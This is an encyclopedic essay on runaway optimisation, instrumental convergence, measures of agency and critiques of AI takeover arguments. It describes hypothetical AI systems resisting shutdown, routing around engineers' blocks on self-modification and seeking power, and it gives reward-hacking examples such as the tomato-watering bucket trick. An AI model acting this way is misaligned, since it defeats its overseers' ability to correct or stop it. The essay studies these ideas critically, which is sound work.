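# Runaway optimisation, goal-directed agents, and what instrumental convergence does and does not establish

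## The claim and its possible meanings

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an optimising process is any process that reliably moves some part of the world towards a small set of outcomes. Chess programs and natural selection both do this, although nothing in natural selection represents a goal. An agent, more narrowly, is a system that selects actions because of their expected effects on its goal. Some writers hold that a strong enough optimising process will defeat any agent, whatever the agent's goal. They usually mean runaway optimisation, in which a process increases its own capacity to optimise, so that its effects compound.

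Most of them base the claim on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The claim can mean several things, and whether the thesis is enough to establish it depends on which meaning is intended.

### A machine that improves itself

Suppose a company uses an AI system to design better AI systems, and a team of engineers oversees it. To use invented numbers, the system starts out doing half as much useful design work each month as the team. The team's capacity stays the same, while the system uses its work to improve itself and becomes 20% more capable every month. It passes the team in the fourth month. After twenty months it does about nineteen times the team's work, and it is hard to see how the engineers could still check what it produces.

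This is runaway feedback, in which the output of a process goes back in and makes the next round larger. The mathematician I. J. Good argued as early as 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would design even better ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started from Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report on the growth rates involved.

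Compounding is not automatic, though. If each month's gain in the same example were half the one before (20%, then 10%, then 5%, and so on), the system would level off at about 73% of the team's capacity and never catch up. The case therefore depends on how much further improvement each round of improvement leads to. Yudkowsky treated this as an open question, and proposed that each side write down the returns it expects so that historical evidence could contradict those expectations.

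People find the case persuasive partly because it doesn't require malice, or even an unusual goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro summarised the point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stop them. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, but that adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

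Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, thought it hopeless for overseers to forbid self-improvement. He argued that if the engineers block the system's access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to altering its code, it can build a second system to do the altered computation, or add a new layer of software on top and alter that. This argument assumes that the system has a goal, can foresee how a change to its code would affect that goal, and is already clever enough to get round its engineers. A process without those features might still improve itself, but the argument gives no reason to think that it would resist anyone who tried to stop it.

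### Goals, means and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it, because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they care about.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used "drives" to mean tendencies that an AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which people do without feeling any urge to do it. An AI system could similarly protect itself without being attached to its own existence. A chess machine, for example, would have a reason to survive only while it had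 more chess to play, whereas most people value their survival for its own sake.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom's examples are an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that cares only about calculating digits of pi. He also borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Even if we call him irrational, he could still be a superb planner.

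An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and be motivated by that discovery to do it. On David Hume's theory of motivation, the discovery would not be enough, because beliefs motivate nobody without some desire. Bostrom did not want to depend on this theory, however. Even if moral knowledge does motivate those who have it, an agent might excel at planning but lack whatever faculty moral knowledge requires, or have another desire strong enough to override that motivation.

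The orthogonality thesis has small exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. As Bostrom noted, it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal of their choice. It supports the larger claim by removing the hope that any process clever enough to defeat humanity would by then share humanity's aims, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would defeat humanity.

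### Three ways to lose

An optimising process can defeat an agent's goals in three ways: by overpowering the agent, outcompeting it for resources, or taking it over from within. All three can be called "subversion", but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. For example, a company can lose its whole market to a rival that has no power over its buildings or staff.

A process overpowers an agent when it acts on the agent directly, by destroying, disabling or confining it, so that the agent can no longer pursue its goals. The test is to compare this with what the agent would have done if the process had left it alone. Omohundro's chess machine overpowers its overseers if it keeps them away from the plug, because they would otherwise have switched it off.

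A process outcompetes an agent by getting to the customers, the energy or the land first, without attacking it. The agent is intact and its goals are unchanged, but it has too little left to achieve them. Handloom weavers lost their trade to mechanised looms in roughly this way. A shrinking share is not enough for subversion, however; the agent must need what the process took to achieve its goals. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If a rival acquires nearly all the steel in the world but leaves enough wire for 32 paperclips, the agent can still achieve its goal. Bostrom used the example to make a different point, that even so modest an agent might go on acquiring resources to check its count again and again, if it gave up nothing by doing so.

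In a takeover from within, the agent's body, staff or hardware keep working but serve different goals. Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a random mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist. The agent may be as capable as before. The change can also start inside the agent, as when one department comes to run a company for the department's benefit.

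A change of goals is a takeover when the agent, judging by the goals it had before, would have prevented the change if it had seen it coming. Not every change fits this description. Agents often drop instrumental goals as they learn more, and people sometimes choose to change their final goals without anyone subverting them. Bostrom's example is a couple who decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake although they do not yet.

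A weed can outcompete a crop, and a tumour can take over a body, without being an agent with a goal. It is harder to imagine a system resisting being switched off unless it can foresee what would happen if it were.

### A process for each agent, or one process for all

"A strong enough process will defeat any agent" is ambiguous in the way that "there is a key for every lock" is ambiguous. On what one might call the tailored reading, for every agent there is some process that could defeat it, and different agents may fall to different processes. On the universal reading, there is a single process that could defeat every agent. Write D(p, a) for "process p could defeat agent a", and the difference is one of order:

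- Tailored: ∀a ∃p D(p, a)
- Universal: ∃p ∀a D(p, a)

The universal reading implies the tailored one, just as a key that opens every lock will open any particular lock. The tailored reading does not imply the universal one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to some move, but no single move beats both of the others.

The tailored reading is easy to satisfy. Any actual agent has limited resources and some blind spot, and we can describe a process that has more resources, a head start and a method fitted exactly to the blind spot. If "could" means only that such a process is conceivable, few people would deny the claim, but very little follows from it. Similarly, a bank learns nothing useful from being told that for every safe there is a conceivable burglar who could open it. A process threatens a particular agent only if it is likely to arise before the agent has fixed the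 weakness.

The universal reading would be alarming if true, but it is far harder to support. It requires a process that wins against opponents it has never met, including agents that have prepared for it and agents that improve themselves just as fast. If the process is itself an agent, "every agent" must mean every *other* agent. If "could defeat" means "would defeat, if they met", at most one such agent can exist, because two would each have to defeat the other.

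The literature calls something close to this position a singleton, meaning a single decision-making order strong enough to prevent any rival from challenging it. Bostrom's most sweeping prediction is that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligent singleton to acquire resources without limit. He wrote that where an agent may face rivals of similar power, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Because the prediction assumes that the agent has no serious opposition, using it to show that the agent would beat its opposition is circular.

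"Strong enough" also needs defining. If it means strong enough to win, the claim is true by definition and rules nothing out, so strength has to be measured without reference to winning. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring it in bits, by how small a target a process hits among all the possible outcomes. But a poet who writes a fine sonnet hits a very small target among the possible strings of letters without gaining an advantage over any rival.

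### What each author meant by an optimiser

Several people developed the claim, and they did not all have the same kind of system in mind. Omohundro (2008) warned of systems that try to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether they are built with neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, meant any process that steers the world towards outcomes high in its explicit or implicit order of preference. He told a commenter that he wrote "optimization processes" instead of "optimizer" partly to include natural selection. Bostrom (2012) offered "optimization process" as a more neutral name for a cognitive system, which might have nothing like human beliefs and desires, but he stated his convergence thesis for agents with final goals.

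In blog essays of the 2010s, the philosopher Nick Land pictured runaway optimisation as intelligence that improves itself and serves no purpose beyond that. He asserted that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage that Malcolm Pollack reproduced in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). By 2023, warnings on AI safety forums about runaway optimisers could refer to something much more specific, a mind that is far more capable than any human, knows its goal and takes active steps towards it.

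Natural selection is an optimiser in Yudkowsky's sense but plainly not in Omohundro's. Someone who cites the history of extinctions to show that optimisers win, and then cites the chess machine to show what the winner will do, has switched from one meaning of "optimiser" to another partway through the argument.

### Four arguments

Defenders of the claim draw on at least four arguments, often without separating them. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, distinguishes two. It considers the view of the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun that there is no reason to expect AI systems to develop a human-like desire for dominance, because these systems did not evolve. One reply is the argument from motive. Whatever an agent's final goal, resources and safety from interference will usually help, so it has a reason to seek them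 at other agents' expense. This is instrumental convergence, which by itself gives the agent a reason to try but does not guarantee success.

The other reply is the argument from selection. When there are many variants of an AI system, those that survive, spread or get chosen more often become more common, whether or not they have any motive to do so.

The company and its engineers illustrate the argument from competition. A process that improves itself outgrows one that does not, and ends up with the resources both need. This argument depends on the returns to self-improvement and on whether the other process in fact stays the same.

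The argument from exploitable weakness starts from flaws in the losing agent. Omohundro described a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles and wastes fuel, and an adversary who notices the loop can charge for every leg of the trip. If every agent has some such inconsistency, each can be exploited by whoever finds it first. Bostrom was less convinced by the parallel argument about inconsistent beliefs, in which the adversary is a bookmaker. He argued that an agent that does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are.

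## Optimisation and agency told apart

Researchers have proposed several ways to define or measure optimisation, and separate tests for agency. A system can rate very highly as an optimiser and still fail the tests for agency.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them. Let N be the number of possible outcomes, and n the number that rank at least as high as the one the process reached. Then:

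optimisation power = −log₂(n / N) bits

Each extra bit means the target is half the size. A safe with 20 two-position switches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If only one combination opens the door, opening it scores 20 bits. If sixteen combinations work, the score is 16 bits.

Suppose two burglars try the safe. One attaches a machine that tries every setting in random order, one a second, which takes six days on average. The other works out how the owner chose the setting and opens the door at the first attempt. Both score 20 bits, as would a toddler who happened to flick the switches the right way, because the formula depends only on the outcome. A high score therefore doesn't show that anyone planned anything.

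The score also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, includes a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody acts. If the owner forgets to lock the safe every other night, the door is open half the time without a burglar, so an open door scores one bit.

The choice of ranking causes more trouble. If you flip a coin thirty times, whatever string comes up is at the top of some ranking, and on that ranking it scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposed crediting a process with preferences only when doing so shortens the description of events, counting the words needed to state the preferences. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description.

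### Reaching a target from many starting points

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The toddler opened the door but fails this test, because a different first flick would have left it shut. Both burglars pass, because they would still open the safe if somebody scrambled the switches halfway through.

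One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving an estimate a small step in the direction that reduces an error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps move it back towards the right answer. In contrast, if someone nudges a billiard ball, the balls all come to rest somewhere else. A bottle cap keeps water in but doesn't bring back a drop that gets out.

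The definition covers the whole system, both what does the optimising and what is optimised, because the two are often inseparable. A tree, for example, has no part that grows the rest. By contrast, a robot that moves a vase is clearly distinct from the vase. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the vase somewhere else, whereas no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place. Flint called this property retargetability and suggested that it might point to something like agency. On this account, goal-directed agents are only some of the world's optimising systems.

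Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divided optimisation differently. A selection process can try out candidates and compare them, and only its final choice matters. A control process acts once, as events unfold. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten paths and keep the best. Suppose the safe destroys its contents after one wrong setting. The burglar with the machine now has almost no chance, while the burglar who worked out the setting does as well as before, even though opening the door still counts as 20 bits.

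Demski thought the bit measure fairly objective for selection, where the candidates are explicit. A controller takes only one path, so applying the measure to it requires someone to decide which other paths were possible. Many systems combine the two. A chess program gets only one attempt at each game, which is control, but it searches through many candidates before every move, which is selection. Control is not the same as agency either, since a thermostat is a controller but not an agent.

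### Three tests for agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. He called this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour from what it believes and wants, without asking how its parts work. This works well for a chess opponent, who will probably take an undefended queen.

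*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the success of such predictions as at least good evidence that the beliefs and wants are real. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that causes it. How useful the stance is also depends on who is using it. Yudkowsky noted that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict humans by modelling their brains like the moving parts of a machine, but people would presumably still be agents when such a mind observed them.

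*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

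They illustrated the test with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The squares are icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice will start choosing left. A clockwork mouse that always sets off to the right would have behaved identically before the change, but afterwards it would still set off to the right and usually miss the cheese.

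MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They compared two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it acts at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular goal with some level of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is the improvement in prediction, at whichever level of competence fits best:

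goal-directedness = average of [log P(action, if it has the goal) − log P(action, if random)]

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the goal-based prediction averages 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and the random one averages log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (one bit), the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

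MacDermott and colleagues presented the score as evidence about goals. In a small simulated world, they enlarged the target region and found that even optimal behaviour then scored lower for the official goal, since hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score also depends heavily on which variables the investigator measures. Any non-random system gets the maximum score if its "goal" can be about its own actions. They noted that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore not be very informative.

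### Eight hard cases

Given a ranking and a baseline, the bit measure assigns a score to every case below, so it can't separate agents from the rest. The other definitions separate them better, but they classify some cases differently. Flint discussed the ball and gradient descent; Demski discussed the thermostat, natural selection and chess programs; and Kenton and colleagues discussed the thermostat. Most of the remaining entries apply a definition to a case that its source does not discuss.

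| Case | Returns to its target after a disturbance? | Selection or control? | Does the intentional stance help? | Would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling into a valley | Yes, after a few kinds of disturbance | Neither | No | No | High for reaching the bottom |
| Thermostat | Yes, together with the heater and room | Control | Barely | No, unless we include its designers | High for room temperature |
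| Natural selection | Yes, while the environment is stable | Selection | As shorthand | Yes, over generations | Depends on the traits measured |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Selection | Barely | Yes, if it recalculates the slope | High for reducing the error |
| Chess engine | Yes, from many positions | Control, with selection inside | Yes | Only if it takes the rules as an input | High for winning |
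| Market | Often | Both | More for firms than for the market | Firms would; for the whole, it depends on the boundary | Depends on the variables |
| Language model without tools | Weakly | Control, of its own text | Often | Sometimes, if the prompt describes the change | Uninformative for its own text |
| Language model with tools | More strongly | Control, often with selection inside | Yes | Often, and it may discover the change itself | Measurable for the task's outcome |

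The goal-directedness measure gives the ball the same score as the perfect mouse, 0.69 on equivalent variables. A ball set down at random to the left or right of the lowest point always rolls towards it, just as the mouse always goes towards the cheese. The scores match because the measure compares the goal-based prediction only with random guessing, although elementary physics predicts the ball's motion equally well. The causal test does separate the two, because a ball that meets a barrier stops there, even if rolling back and around would take it to the bottom. Flint imagined adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot would lift the ball over the barrier, so the whole system could cope with many more disturbances.

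A thermostat responds to its surroundings, but only in the way its designers expected. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) imagined connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. Kenton and colleagues used a similar thought experiment and also concluded that the thermostat alone is not an agent. However, they counted the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. They applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process is an agent by their definition, but the finished policy generally isn't.

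By that reasoning, natural selection passes the test too. If soot darkens the tree trunks, dark moths survive better, and after enough generations most of the moths are dark. But nothing foresaw this, and many pale moths died along the way. Kenton and colleagues allowed their mouse to learn about the ice through repeated trials, so their test doesn't distinguish predicting the effect of a change from learning it through failure. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition on theirs, but explicitly requires that an agent can represent how its actions relate to outcomes, which natural selection can't do.

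Gradient descent can go either way. Flint's square-root program contains the slope as a fixed formula. If you changed only the line that defines the error, the program would go on finding the square root of two, much like the thermostat after its rewiring. Software for training neural networks usually recalculates the slope from whatever error its users specify, so it does adapt. (Whether the network it produces is an agent is a separate matter.)

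A chess engine can respond to any move its opponent makes, but it can't adapt to a new rule unless it takes the rules as an input. Even then, it models only the game. An ordinary engine, however strong, won't try to stop anyone switching it off, because its only options are chess moves. Omohundro's chess machine, which does resist being switched off, would need a model of far more than chess.

A market can fit Flint's definition of optimisation. After a bad harvest, the price of wheat rises, farmers plant more, and the price often comes back down. A firm that adjusts its price to its customers passes the causal test for agency, but it's less clear whether the market itself passes, or only the firms and people in it. The test can't settle this, because someone has to choose the variables before applying it.

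What a language model does, and whether it counts as an agent, can depend on what surrounds it. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a forum thread, contrasts a raw language model with AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. AlphaGo plays to win from any position, while a raw language model may do something radically different if its initial prompt changes. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent as a system with a goal, a way of generating courses of action, lasting memory and an interface with an environment. A language model that keeps nothing between prompts doesn't meet this definition, but an engineer can build an agent from it, without changing the network, by running it in a loop with a task, a memory and some tools.

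Such systems also complicate Kenton and colleagues' verdict on finished policies. That verdict suits a game-playing network that can learn only during training. But they were confident that humans pass the test partly because we can easily tell a person that the consequences of their actions have changed. We can also tell a language model this, and one with tools might not need to be told, because it can run a command, read the error message and try something else.

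### Ability, goals and what is inside

A system may miss a target because it isn't aiming at it or because it isn't good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

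In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a height on its own, then calculated how tall a tower it should be able to build. A poor measurer that does its best therefore scores 1, higher than a good measurer that makes too little effort. Most models fell short, often because they took too few measurements. The models tested were those available in spring 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between having an ability and using it still holds.

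Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of this kind can be objective. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so it looks just like a search for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness. A harder problem is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. We could separate these by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions that no test has yet separated and that a new situation might reveal.

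Levine describes a more encouraging result about beliefs, a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. It concerns an agent whose decisions remain close to the best possible under a wide range of changes to its environment. If we know the agent's goal, we can work out from its choices an approximately correct causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to the goal. The theorem doesn't show how, or even whether, the agent represents this model internally. It also requires us to know the goal. Without that or some other assumption, we can't determine both the agent's goal and its beliefs from its behaviour. A delivery drone that leaves a pizza on a motorway might have a strange goal, or its map might label the motorway as the customer's address.

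Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B cross simulated grids one step at a time, and trained probes, small models used to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence of a goal than success at the task alone, although a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

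In their behavioural tests, the model reached its goal 98.9% of the time in grids that had a key but no door for it to open. That success rate does not show that the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, or that three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might reasonably conclude that it was trying to collect keys.

### Kind, degree or description

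*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling a system an agent requires four prior choices: where the system ends, which variables identify the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the room to that temperature. Abel and colleagues hold that ruling out such goals requires a further principle, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

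Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. They sort systems into three classes: those that simply react, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. Only the third class can contain agents. They intend this as an objective difference of kind, but their own examples suggest it's hard to apply without making choices like those Abel and colleagues describe. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control.

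Other writers treat agency as a matter of degree. Foster places systems on a continuum from fixed procedures, through planners, to systems that generate open-ended courses of action. Levine suggests measuring how long skilled humans take to do the tasks at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. On one set of software tasks, this rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. The measure tracks something important about agents, but it leaves "goal" undefined.

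These views are easier to reconcile than they look. Once we agree on what the system is and which effects we are interested in, we can change those effects and see whether its behaviour changes. People who disagree about the word "agent" should still get the same result, just as observers in different frames of reference measure different speeds for two cars but agree on whether they collide. Systems differ by degree in how many changes they can handle and how far ahead they can plan. The difference between adjusting only after a failure and adjusting because a model predicts one looks more like a difference of kind, though such models can be better or worse.

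The arguments from competition and selection don't depend on any of this, because a weed can take a crop's light and a variant can spread without either representing anything.

The argument from motive depends on agency, because a system can't act to prevent being stopped unless it can foresee it. Natural selection and an ordinary chess engine can't do that, but a language model with tools might. If agency comes in degrees, the tendency to seek survival and resources may too. We can describe a thermostat stuck at 20°C as having a goal, but we don't expect it to protect its wiring. If a system's goal is only a convenient way to describe its past behaviour, we can't use that goal to predict what the system will do when someone threatens to switch it off.

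At least in Omohundro's version, the argument from exploitable weakness applies only to an agent or something close to one. An adversary can charge a traveller for driving in circles only if the traveller has preferences and acts on them.

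## Instrumental convergence in three strengths

The argument from motive starts with a list of means that agents would find useful whatever their final goals. Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists both include survival, stable goals, self-improvement and resources, and Bostrom added better technology. Omohundro also expected a self-improving system to study its own workings, state its goals explicitly and remove any inconsistency that others could exploit.

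Getting from such a list to the disempowerment of humanity takes several more assumptions, and most of the dispute is about those.

### The items on the lists

Bostrom derived self-preservation mainly from the idea that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. This reason disappears if the agent can finish its task today, or if something else would finish it equally well. A program that can run exact copies of itself loses little when one copy stops. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes copying as protection, especially if the copies are far apart. The original would usually still guard itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

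Bostrom thought that preserving goals was more basic than survival for software agents. An agent is more likely to work towards its present goal next year if it still has that goal, whatever hardware it runs on. There are exceptions. An agent whose goal is to become compassionate has to change. An agent short of storage might delete a part of its goal that it never expects to use. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with a third exception, in which an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals see it. If they know that it would retaliate even at a loss to itself, they have a reason to leave it alone.

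Self-improvement benefits every later decision, so an agent with a long future has a lot to gain from it. But thinking takes time and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be clever itself. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its brain. The value of self-improvement also depends on how the goal is worded. Omohundro imagined a chess robot that has to maximise the number stored in its register of games won. It doesn't need to get better at chess, because it can increase the number directly.

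Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what an agent values, but the agent has to spend resources to acquire it and learn to use it. Bostrom thought the handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms. Even a singleton, such as a world government, might leave some weapons uninvented if it wasn't sure of its own stability, in case it fell apart and others got hold of them.

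Resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro's chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom expected a singleton to want unlimited resources because acquiring them would take so little effort. A single probe that builds copies of itself could gradually settle much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or computers to plan with. However, Bostrom accepted that expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks this technology, or that arrives after its rivals have taken everything. Some goals also discourage acquiring resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few as possible.

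This leaves open what "useful" means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a means is convergent only if, for most goals, no alternative would do better. Being better than doing nothing isn't enough. For example, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco is better than not going, but we shouldn't predict that travellers will pay that much if someone else sells the same ticket for $400. Very general means such as "acquire resources" may pass this test, while specific ones such as "mine with pickaxes" probably fail it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the two leading accounts supports the dangerous form of convergence.

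### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains an inference. Certain means would help with a wide range of goals, he wrote, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated the two halves and added a stronger claim:

- *Goal Realization*: certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
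- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrated the gaps with money. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, so Goal Realization holds. It doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught, because concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law can outweigh the usefulness of the money.

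Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization only if agents can see that the means would help, act on their goals fairly consistently, and value nothing else enough to outweigh the gain. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows a similar distinction by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, and concludes that the strength of both claims depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

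The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a matter of degree. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, as most people do. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks permanent control of the human race. Thorstad attributes this partly to most people finding the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, not only to their poor chances of success. The catastrophic claim holds only if agents keep wanting more long after most people would have stopped, and care so little about the people in their way that they would accept harming them. Even then, the claim covers only what agents would attempt, because the phrase "if they succeeded" leaves open whether they could succeed.

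One can fairly object that human restraint is poor evidence about machines, since people evolved to live in groups and the orthogonality thesis allows for a brilliant planner with no scruples. But that thesis is only about which minds are possible. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about what a wide range of agents would probably do, so a defender needs some reason to expect unscrupulous agents to be common enough to matter.

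### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built the best-known argument of this kind. It concerns the risk that misaligned AI systems, roughly those whose goals differ from the ones people would want them to have, will cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Thorstad labelled each premise. The last column shows where instrumental convergence enters the argument, on Thorstad's reading.

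| Premise | What Carlsmith expects by 2070 | Does convergence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | No |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | No |
| Alignment Difficulty | It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Yes: it is hard to find useful goals for which power would be no help |
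| Power-Seeking | Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | Yes: power helps with many different goals |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered | In part: a system with a reason to survive would resist attempts to switch it off |
| Catastrophe | This will be an existential catastrophe | No |

Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If we gave each one an illustrative 80%, the conclusion would have a probability of about 26%. That is far from certain, but a 26% chance of losing control of the world is too large to ignore.

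Carlsmith wrote "some" in the fourth premise, so the argument doesn't require most AI agents to seek power over people. A small minority would be enough if the problem then grew as the fifth premise describes. Thorstad's catastrophic claim is about a wide range of agents, so someone could reject it and still accept Carlsmith's argument.

### How misaligned is misaligned?

Thorstad called one common route to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit "the argument from misalignment". It has two premises: people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity.

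Thorstad objected that these premises need different kinds of misalignment. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and it would not be surprising if developers deployed many such systems. But such a system has no particular reason to overthrow anyone. For the second premise to be plausible, the misalignment must be extreme. The agent might hardly mind some kinds of human disempowerment, or it might value something else so much that the gains far outweigh the loss. For example, an agent that values each new factory at 1 and counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 would disempower humanity if it expected to gain 1,001 factories by doing so.

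There is evidence that training can produce the wrong goal. A system rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the tomatoes, and stopped watering them. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and went on to deforest new environments. Thorstad accepted such cases but pointed out that many involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the extreme misalignment the argument requires.

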